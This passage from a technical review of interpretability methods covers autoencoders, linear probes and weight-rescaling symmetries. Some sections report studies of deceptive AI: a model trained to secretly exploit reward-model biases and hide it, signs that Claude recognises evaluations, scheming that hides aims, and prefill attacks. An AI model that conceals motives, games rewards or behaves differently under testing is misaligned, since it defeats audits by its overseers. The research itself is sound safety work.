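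This may be because the autoencoders learned the model's concepts badly. Another possible reason is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do poorly here. The autoencoders did help the researchers clean their data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions.

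Other tests had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found no way to combine autoencoder probes with standard probes that consistently beat the standard probes alone. Simple methods also matched the autoencoders at finding accidental patterns and poor data. However, Anthropic researchers found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

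In all these tasks, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders but still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic developed another tool for this kind of open-ended search, which describes activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word's vector and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

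‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with more reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The usual score for an autoencoder is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the variance of the activations. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

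This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable. The two copies could develop a code, such as "Paris" for every activation that represents an angry user, and still reconstruct the activations well. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on readable summaries, then penalise the verbaliser for moving far from that style. Paraphrasing the resulting descriptions or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

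That meaning can still be wrong. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. A false claim like this can help the reconstructor because it points to the right topic. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

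A high score can also come from repeating the input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of the original text, with no description, and it scored 0.64. A natural language autoencoder that read activations from 12 positions scored about 0.8, so 0.64 is a fairer baseline for it than zero. They also found that some abilities, such as naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem, declined late in training while reconstruction kept improving.

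### Testing the descriptions by use

The training score doesn't show that a description is true, so the case for the tool depends on what people can do with it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on the tool.

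The auditing benchmark is a harder test. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers first trained it on documents about an invented study listing 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent, also a Claude model, succeeds if it discovers that the target knows it is exploiting known biases.

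According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test.

Several details limit this result. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the invented study almost immediately, and the new tool didn't help them further. It did raise the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, because they mostly searched data from after pretraining. Descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which may favour a tool that supplies such evidence.

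A 15% success rate is useful for finding problems but gives little reassurance when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden motive, and an audit finds a real motive 15% of the time and never reports a false one. After one audit that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden motive falls only to 0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5), or about 46%. More audits would lower it further only if they did not all fail for the same reason, such as reading the wrong layer.

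The descriptions also suggest that Claude recognises tests more often than its written reasoning shows. Anthropic reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs. Šekrst and Geld object that the signs would also become less common if the activations represented only how artificial a prompt looks. Researchers may not need to resolve this objection to compare the realism of two tests, but they do need to resolve it to learn why the model behaved well.

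Researchers outside Anthropic have also had some success. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They described the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases.

### Hidden behaviour unlike anything tested

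In each of these successes, researchers had planted the hidden behaviour or could check the answer in some other way. People who want certificates worry about models where neither is possible. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025. Gao argues that understanding matters most when researchers can't tell from behaviour which hypothesis is true, for instance when a model may be scheming (behaving well only to hide other aims). Future systems may also differ greatly from current ones, and a developer who doesn't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working.

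Suppose a lie detector catches all 100 lies that researchers have planted. If it missed 3% of such lies, it would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 100, so its miss rate on them is probably below 3%. But the test doesn't measure its miss rate on other kinds of lies. Google DeepMind acknowledges this risk, giving the example of a detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

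A commenter on the team's post makes a similar point about prefill attacks, in which a researcher writes the start of a model's answer (for example, "My secret plan is") and lets the model continue. These attacks work well on current models, but a more capable model might recognise the trick. The commenter suggests testing this now by teaching a model about prefill attacks and checking whether the attacks still work.

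Success on planted behaviour may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict how an edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in auditing games with narrowly trained models. On the new task, none of three tools, including natural language autoencoders, did better than a predictor that saw only the transcript. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings did not change this result. When an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

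This supports Gao's worry, but another practical task exposed the failure. Pragmatic researchers can therefore respond by choosing more varied and realistic tasks. They can't do this for behaviour that appears only in situations nobody can reproduce.

### What certificates leave out

On the pragmatic view, certificates also fail to cover behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know, for example, whether it will deceive users in such situations. A certificate, as He and colleagues define it, is a claim that one number, F, is above a threshold, c, so someone must first define F. In one of their analyses, F is system integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. Researchers have not agreed on a number that measures deception.

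Other guarantees are also narrow. The compact proofs cover the accuracy of small transformers on one task, and certified circuits are guaranteed to agree with the full model only within a chosen region of inputs. A company could have all of these guarantees for its model and still not know whether to release it.

Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available measures of understanding, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He considers this a reason to keep working, and points to recent circuits that use only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small, which explains a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. However, the simpler circuits come from models trained specially to be interpretable.

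A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that anyone can fully understand a large model. To be certain of one answer about it, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could make the answer wrong, which requires knowing the whole model. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

Google DeepMind does not want that work to stop, but would judge it, like any other method, by whether it helps with a task. A narrow certificate could meet this standard if a decision depended on the quantity it covers. For instance, a bound on the probability of one catastrophic output would matter to a company even if it explained nothing else about the model.

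## What a linear measurement can show

A company can use a linear probe to detect harmful requests without knowing why the probe works, but a researcher who wants to draw a conclusion about the network's structure from the same probe has to know what its linearity contributes. Researchers use "linear" for three different properties, and a network can have one without the others.

### Three meanings of linearity

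The most common meaning is linear readability. A property y is linearly readable from the activations h if some weights w and a constant b give, for each input x,

w · h(x) + b ≈ y(x)

Lee, Canby and colleagues argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that a claim about linear representation is testable only if the researcher specifies the model, layer, property, set of inputs and allowed error.

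Linearity can also describe interventions. Let E(v) be the change in the output when an experimenter adds v to the activations. Effects are linear if they are proportional to the size of the change and add up:

E(tv) = tE(v) and E(u + v) = E(u) + E(v)

Researchers rely on this when they ablate components one at a time and treat each result as that component's share of the behaviour.

Finally, a measurement m is additive if its value for two independent parts P and Q is the sum of their separate values:

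m(P and Q) = m(P) + m(Q)

Surprise in bits is additive for independent events. Events with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8 carry 2 and 3 bits, and together they have a probability of 1/32, which is 5 bits. The participation ratio is not additive, so dividing a combined ratio among its parts would be meaningless. Four directions of variance 1 have a ratio of 4 and a single direction of variance 9 has a ratio of 1, but all five together have a ratio of 13²/85, or about 2.

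A network that outputs max(a, b) has readable parts whose effects don't add. Suppose a = b = 1:

| Intervention | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Remove a | 1 | 0 |
| Remove b | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | −1 |

The effects of removing each part separately add up to 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1. The effects aren't proportional either, since raising a by 1 raises the output by 1, while lowering a by 1 doesn't change it. A linear probe reads a and b perfectly throughout, so a successful probe doesn't show that effects are additive or proportional.

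Language models can behave like this when other components compensate for an ablated one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends intervening on several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that single-variable checks miss. Ablating every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes 10,296 interventions. Even those would miss a three-way backup such as max(a, b, c), where the output doesn't change until all three parts are ablated.

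The best direction for reading a property can also differ from the direction that changes it. Suppose a concept shifts two activations by (1, 1), but the second activation also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. The best probe gives the second activation little weight, so its weights are close to (1, 0), but adding the concept requires adding (1, 1). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though software stores both as lists of the same length. A successful probe is therefore not evidence that adding its weights to the activations will add the concept.

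### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that networks store concepts as directions became popular with word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one gender direction separated both pairs. How well the pattern held depended heavily on the test. According to Lee and colleagues, one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early benchmark but under 30% in a larger one.

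Barez and colleagues state the modern hypothesis as two claims about a direction φ for each concept. The projection φ · h(x) approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the activations changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Elhage and colleagues popularised the name in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used it that year and 447 in 2025. A single counterexample refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers every feature a network uses, but no counterexample can refute the weak form, which covers only some features. Many papers cite the weak form to justify using linear tools, although the evidence they cite often concerns a different layer or kind of feature.

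A model trained on records of the board game Othello shows how linear readability can be informative. Linear probes reached 62 to 75% accuracy when classifying stones as black or white, but 99% in a middle layer when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Both labellings describe the same board, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. The probes could have failed on both labellings and did poorly on one, so their success on the other shows which description is easy to read linearly from the network.

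That description may still be incomplete. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* finds that the directions for different squares and colours share a structure. The network combines one set of vectors for squares with another for colours, which a list of separate directions doesn't capture.

### Does the architecture force linearity?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, explain the success of linear methods by how transformers pass information along. Attention heads copy information through weight matrices, and a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next word. Suppose one of these linear steps reads a concept from an activation h as w · h, where w is a fixed vector. Two texts that express the concept equally must give the same value of w · h, so their activations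 can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, and the concept lies along the same direction in every context.

If so, the vector for the word "France" should give the direction for indirect mentions of France, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Saurez and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Llama 3 8B with countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions. In 86 to 98% of the heads, depending on the category, the vectors for class words were closer to indirect examples of their own class than to examples of other classes.

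However, the proof applies only to concepts that a linear step can decode, and it doesn't show that a network uses only such concepts. Network A's relu units read x through linear weights, yet the network computes |x|, which is not a linear function of x. A transformer's feed-forward layers also apply a nonlinear function after multiplying by a matrix, so they can use information that no linear probe could read.

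Saurez and colleagues also tested what happens without a linear last step. They trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97 and replaced the unembedding with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded as well. This suggests that a linear last step pushes networks towards linear representations, but the evidence comes from one small task.

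If a network's architecture makes linear representations likely whatever the network learns, finding one is weaker evidence about what it learned. Suppose a probe would succeed 95% of the time if training had taught the network a concept, and 90% of the time if it hadn't. A success then raises the probability that the network learned the concept from 50% to only 51%.

The architecture doesn't make everything readable, though. Both Othello labellings came from the same network, and only one was easy to read. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found similar variation between language models. The study's probes predicted how badly a model would do on each token, even after controlling for the model's confidence in its output, which removed 60% of the raw correlation on average. Among Pythia models trained with the same recipe, the remaining correlation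 was 0.21 to 0.38 in six configurations. It was only about 0.10 in three runs, all with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, which is no more than random or shuffled probes can reach.

Carmichael followed two of these models through training. Both had the signal at the earliest checkpoint, and one lost it while its predictions kept improving. All the models have linear interfaces, so the interfaces alone don't guarantee that a signal stays readable. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the models may never read this signal themselves.

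Linear structure also depends on the training data. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which linear relations appeared for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and chief executives. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that dates and places can be read linearly from word vectors because words for nearby times or places tend to appear together. It finds the same pattern in several larger kinds of model. A linear map of the world could therefore come mostly from word statistics, whatever the architecture.

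### Properties already present in the input

A linear probe may succeed before the network has processed anything. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 1B to tell sentences with positive adjectives from sentences with negative ones. The probe was 100% accurate on the input vectors, before the first layer. None of the test adjectives appeared in the training set, but the probe still classified them correctly because adjectives with similar meanings, such as "glorious" and "wonderful", have similar input vectors.

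Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor the "not" gives the answer alone. The probe's accuracy started at 50% and reached 88% at layer 5 and 100% by layer 8. Both probes reached 100%, but only the one for negated phrases is evidence that the layers had computed something.

Input vectors also explain much of the evidence for more complex concepts. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe for ambition reached 87% accuracy using the average of a text's input vectors in Llama 3 8B. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe largely to two features in the first layer, one of which responds to insults about a person's intelligence. The same method found no such early features for truthfulness.

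*World Properties without World Models* (2026) used static vectors, which represent each name the same way in every context, to predict the coordinates of places (R² = 0.79) and people's year of death (R² = 0.80). These scores matched those of Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama 2 7B on year of death. The paper recommends reporting every such result next to the score from static vectors on the same items, which takes little compute and requires no access to the model.

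Probes sometimes outperform a strong baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reanalysed Llama 2's results for places around the world and in the United States. The spelling of the names accounted for half to two-thirds of the raw R², but the probes recovered 63 to 77% of what remained. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predicted which capabilities a request calls for. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier that only counted words by 12 to 23 percentage points. In both cases, the evidence for learned structure is the improvement over the baseline, which is smaller than the probes' overall score.

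### Syntax probes and syntactic behaviour

A network may also compute a property that a probe can read, but not use it. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) looked for a connection between readability and use in 32 models. They used probes to try to recover which words in a sentence depend on which, such as a verb on its subject. They then compared each model's probe score with its accuracy on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

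Probe scores had no statistically significant relationship with BLiMP accuracy overall. With one standard probe, a score 10 points higher went with a BLiMP accuracy 1.3 points higher (p = 0.117). Of 13 linguistic phenomena, only the agreement of words like "herself" with the words they refer to showed a significant correlation. That correlation may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained only on word similarity correlated strongly with a different BLiMP test, on irregular word forms.

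Agarwal and colleagues then looked at individual sentences in some of the hardest tests. They checked whether the probe found the most important link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. The two outcomes matched in only 40 to 60% of cases, depending on the model.

With only 32 models, the study could have missed a modest relationship. The p-value implies a 95% interval for the overall effect of roughly −0.4 to 3 points for every 10 points of probe score. Comparing models also can't show that any one of them ignores the syntax in its activations. Showing that would require intervening on the directions the probe found. But the result means that probe accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar.

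### Geometry that random directions share

Some claims go beyond readability and describe how the directions for different concepts are arranged. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the linear representation hypothesis to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". They reported that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and that categories such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a regular shape.

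In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same geometry where it shouldn't exist, both for categories of random, unrelated objects and in an unembedding matrix with random weights. The vectors for joy and sadness were roughly perpendicular, although opposites should point in opposite directions.

The cause is a preparatory step called whitening, which rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. With few enough words, this can make all their vectors perpendicular. Suppose six words, a to f, have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we invent a category "blegg" for a, b and c. Its vector is their average, (a + b + c)/3. The dot product of this vector with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. "Blegg" is therefore perpendicular to the difference between a and "blegg", just as "animal" is to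 the difference between "mammal" and "animal". Any other three of the words would give the same result.

A real vocabulary has more words than the model has dimensions, so the vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular. But two random directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions are typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Golechha and colleagues therefore undermine the claim about geometry, but not the simpler claim that a linear function can separate words for animals from other words.

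### Circles and other curves

A network can also represent a concept along a curve. Lee and colleagues list examples, including circles for days of the week and months of the year, spirals for numbers used in addition, and concentric layers for positions in a sequence.

Suppose a network places the days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. Steering the activations along this line moves the network into a state that represents no day, while steering around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) reports that steering along such curves changes behaviour more cleanly than adding a straight vector. It also describes a general addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

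These results refute the idea that every concept has one direction, but they don't rule out linearity in a broader sense. For example, a linear probe with two outputs can read a day's position on the circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles can arise when a network compresses many one-dimensional features that are correlated in the data, so a circle need not have a function of its own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025) reports that its authors knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and represents nonlinearly.

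### When the map can be any function

Distributed alignment search usually looks for an algorithm's variables in a rotated version of the activations. The definition of a match between network and algorithm doesn't require limiting the search to rotations, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, almost any network matches any algorithm for its task. Giving instruments more freedom therefore has a drawback, even though curved representations seem to be a good reason to do it.

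The proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs give different activations in every layer;
- activations exist in every layer that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Because no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore match each input's activations to the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After an interchange intervention, it can also select activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The intervention then succeeds even though the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm's computation.

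Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models of up to 410 million weights on picking the right name in a sentence. A nonlinear map gave a perfect match even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

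Linearity is used here to limit the map so that a claim about the network can fail, which is a different role from the one it has in the linear representation hypothesis. But a linear map may miss a variable that the network represents along a curve, and a map flexible enough to find that variable may also find variables that don't exist. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards the linear hypothesis because the linear maps tracked training, but concede that they can't formally justify this preference. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

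Testing on new inputs partly solves this problem. When the researchers trained the nonlinear map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, which suggests it had memorised names. Linear maps need the same test, because a linear probe on 4,096 activations can fit almost any labelling of 4,097 training examples. Linearity therefore hardly restricts what the probe can fit unless the probe is tested on examples outside its training set.

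### Linear maps can mislead too

Even a map restricted to linear functions can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output.

Suppose a language model stores a subject's gender in g (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman") and its grammatical number in n (−1 for singular, +1 for plural), and chooses "is" or "are" from n alone. A researcher looks for a variable that makes women take plural verbs, though no competent model should have one. An allowed linear map describes the activations by u = g and v = n − g, so n = u + v. For "The man", g and n are both −1, so v = 0. If the researcher replaces u with its value for "The woman", which is 1, and leaves v unchanged, n becomes 1 + 0 = 1 and the model writes "are". The intervention makes gender appear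 to control the verb, although the unmodified model never uses g to choose it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a false gender variable in Pythia-1b. They then examined a more plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. They could not find it reliably with rotations alone. They could with an only slightly more flexible map, but the geometry again showed two joined directions. Removing these directions lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so its addition hardly depended on them. The max(a, b) example is a reason for some caution, since another part of the model could have compensated for the loss.

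### What would settle the question

To test how much of the linearity comes from the architecture, researchers could train language models on the same text, some with a linear last step and some with a nonlinear one. They could then compare which concepts linear probes can read in each layer. The experiment with division modulo 97 is a small version of this. Lee and colleagues point out that the mathematical arguments they review apply to the last layer, but linear probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. An architectural explanation would also have to account for this mismatch.

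To test whether linearity is only a convention, a researcher could fit a linear and a nonlinear map to the same trained network, test both on new names, and repeat the procedure on networks with random weights. If the nonlinear map finds a variable in the trained network that the linear map misses, predicts the effects of interventions on new names, and fails on the random networks, then the restriction to linear maps was too strict for that variable. If only the linear map passes these tests, the network probably represents the variable linearly.

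A linear probe's success is evidence about what a network learned only if the probe could have failed. The probe should do better on the trained layers than on either the input vectors or random layers. To show that the network uses the property, the researcher should also predict how much adding the direction at several strengths will change the output, and check that removing it impairs the behaviour. Leung's probe for negated phrases passes the comparison with the input vectors, but Leung leaves the interventions for the next experiment. A probe's success will probably be stronger evidence for some concepts than for others. The word vectors already separate "wonderful" from "terrible", but the layers have to compute that "not terrible" is positive.

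## Which changes of scale must leave a measurement unchanged

To predict what a direction does at several strengths, a researcher needs a unit of strength. Adding a vector of length 5 is a large change to activations of length 10 and a tiny one to activations of length 1,000. Most measurements inside a network raise some problem of this kind, and researchers use "scale" for four different things:

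- the size of the weights, which can change while the network's function stays the same;
- the units of the activations;
- the level of loss at which someone explains the network (loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better);
- the size of the model.

### Rescaling weights

A ReLU unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes relu(x). With an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, it computes 0.1 × relu(10x), which is the same function. The sum of squared weights, a common measure of a network's size, rises from 2 to 100.01, while the product of the two weights stays at 1.

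Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the general rule. Suppose part of a network computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is the activation function. If multiplying by a matrix g before σ has the same effect as multiplying by a matrix ρ(g) after it, so that

σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z) for every z,

then replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged. For relu, g can multiply each unit by its own positive number. For tanh, another common activation function, it can flip signs. With no activation function at all, any invertible matrix works.

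Normalisation layers allow further changes of scale. Batch normalisation subtracts a unit's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation, so it turns (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) into the same three numbers. The weights before it can therefore grow tenfold without other weights having to shrink to compensate.

Attention allows many more changes that leave the output the same. The product of a head's query and key matrices determines which positions the head attends to, and the product of its value and output matrices determines what it copies from them. Only these products affect the output, so one matrix in each pair can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the other is multiplied by the inverse. The heads of GPT-2 small have 64 channels, which gives 64² = 4,096 independent changes per pair. With two pairs in each of 144 heads, the weights can move in about 1.2 million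 directions without affecting the function. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes working in a smaller space, where networks that differ only in ways like these count as the same network.

### Flat minima

Rescaling first caused problems for the theory that networks do well on new data because training finds flat minima rather than sharp ones. At a flat minimum, the loss stays low even if the weights change somewhat. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that most definitions of flatness depend on the scale of the weights.

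Suppose the ReLU unit should output 1 when x = 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)², where a and b are its two weights. The loss is zero at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1). The greatest curvature at such a minimum is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make this curvature arbitrarily large in any ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided it isn't already zero. Another definition of flatness uses the volume of the connected low-loss region around the minimum. That volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weights, because the region continues along the curve ab = 1, so the definition can't be used to rank minima.

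A sharp minimum can therefore generalise exactly as well as a flat one. But ordinary training rarely produces weights like 10 and 0.1, so flatness might still predict generalisation among the networks people actually train. The evidence is mixed. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved that flatness implies generalisation for some two-layer ReLU networks, but found that in other settings some of the flattest networks generalise badly.

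### Scores computed from weights alone

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) makes a similar argument against metrics that score a layer from its weights without running the network. The best known is α, the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix. In the fitted law, the density of eigenvalues at λ is proportional to λ^−α. In Martin and Mahoney's theory, well-trained layers have an α between 2 and 6, lower values suggest overfitting, and higher values suggest too little training.

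Researchers have used α to prune language models, set learning rates and decide when to stop training. *SETOL* (2025) derives a link between smaller α and layer quality, and *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) also treats that link as real. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) applies α to privacy and uses a narrower good range of 2 to 4.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested related metrics, including the largest singular value, the entropy of the spectrum and the stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. Multiplying a whole layer by b multiplies every eigenvalue by b², so any metric based on the size of the eigenvalues can take any value. The stable rank and α do not change, because they depend only on ratios between eigenvalues.

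The eigenvalues of WWᵀ and the stable rank of a layer's weight matrix W can change when each ReLU unit is rescaled by its own factor. If a layer has two ReLU units and W is the identity, both eigenvalues are 1 and the stable rank is 2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the eigenvalues to 100 and 1 and the stable rank to 1.01, without changing the network's function. If the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, the eigenvalues become the squares of the chosen factors, so they can be made to follow any power law.

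For α, Mason-Williams and colleagues instead replaced the weights of one layer at a time. Re-initialising a layer restores the values it had before training, and re-randomising it draws new values from the same distribution. Earlier work had found that many networks have layers that tolerate such replacements.

They trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits. Average accuracy was 96.8%, and the average α of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. Re-initialising the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by less than 2 points but often moved α far outside the good range. Re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to about chance, yet α varied over much the same range as before. The mean rank correlation between α and accuracy was −0.05.

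In larger models, they re-randomised one layer at a time. The table shows the average result for the layers that compute queries, keys and values. ResNet34 has no attention, so its result is the average for the second convolution in each block. Accuracy is measured on ImageNet photographs for the first two models and on next-token prediction for the others.

| Model | Accuracy intact | Accuracy after | α after |
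|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.3% | 36.4% | 23.9 |
| Vision transformer | 79.1% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | 36.5% | 16.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% | 43.6% | 22.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 47.7% | 41.6% | 33.6 |

Over all layers, the mean rank correlation between α and performance was between −0.13 and 0.01 in the first four models. In Pythia-1B, it ranged from −0.67 to 0.12 depending on layer type.

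An α in the good range, between 2 and 6, doesn't guarantee a good layer either. About 17% of untrained 512 × 512 layers had an α in that range. When Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the singular values during training so that α stayed between 18 and 20, the digit networks still reached 90.2% accuracy. Keeping α between 2 and 6 made no meaningful difference. They suggest that trained networks usually have an α in the good range partly because of how people initialise them.

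The replacements preserve the function only approximately. Re-initialising the fourth layer of a digit classifier left 97% of its predictions unchanged but raised the loss by 0.32, and Pythia-1B lost 5 to 15 points of accuracy, depending on the type of layer replaced. Rescaling single units preserves the function exactly, and it also changes α.

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they mostly compare random layers with one another, and the α of such layers differs largely by chance. A re-randomised layer is also an untrained layer, so an α of 18 describes it correctly, and the vision transformer doesn't depend much on that layer. The experiments therefore refute the claim that a good network needs a good α in every layer, but they are less informative about whether α can distinguish trained layers from untrained ones. The finding that 17% of untrained layers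 have an α in the good range is more direct evidence on that question.

Mason-Williams and colleagues recommend metrics that use data. One of them, the share of neurons that switch on for different inputs after the layer is modified, had a rank correlation of −0.78 with accuracy. But this metric compares the modified layer with the original, which gives it information that α doesn't have.

### Path metrics

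The product of the two weights stayed at 1 when the ReLU unit was rescaled, and Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, build a measure from such products. A path leads from an input through successive units to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. (If units have biases, some paths start at a unit.) Let Φ(θ) be the list of all path values for weights θ, and R_θ(x) the network's output on x. For two sets of weights θ and θ′,

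‖R_θ(x) − R_θ′(x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁

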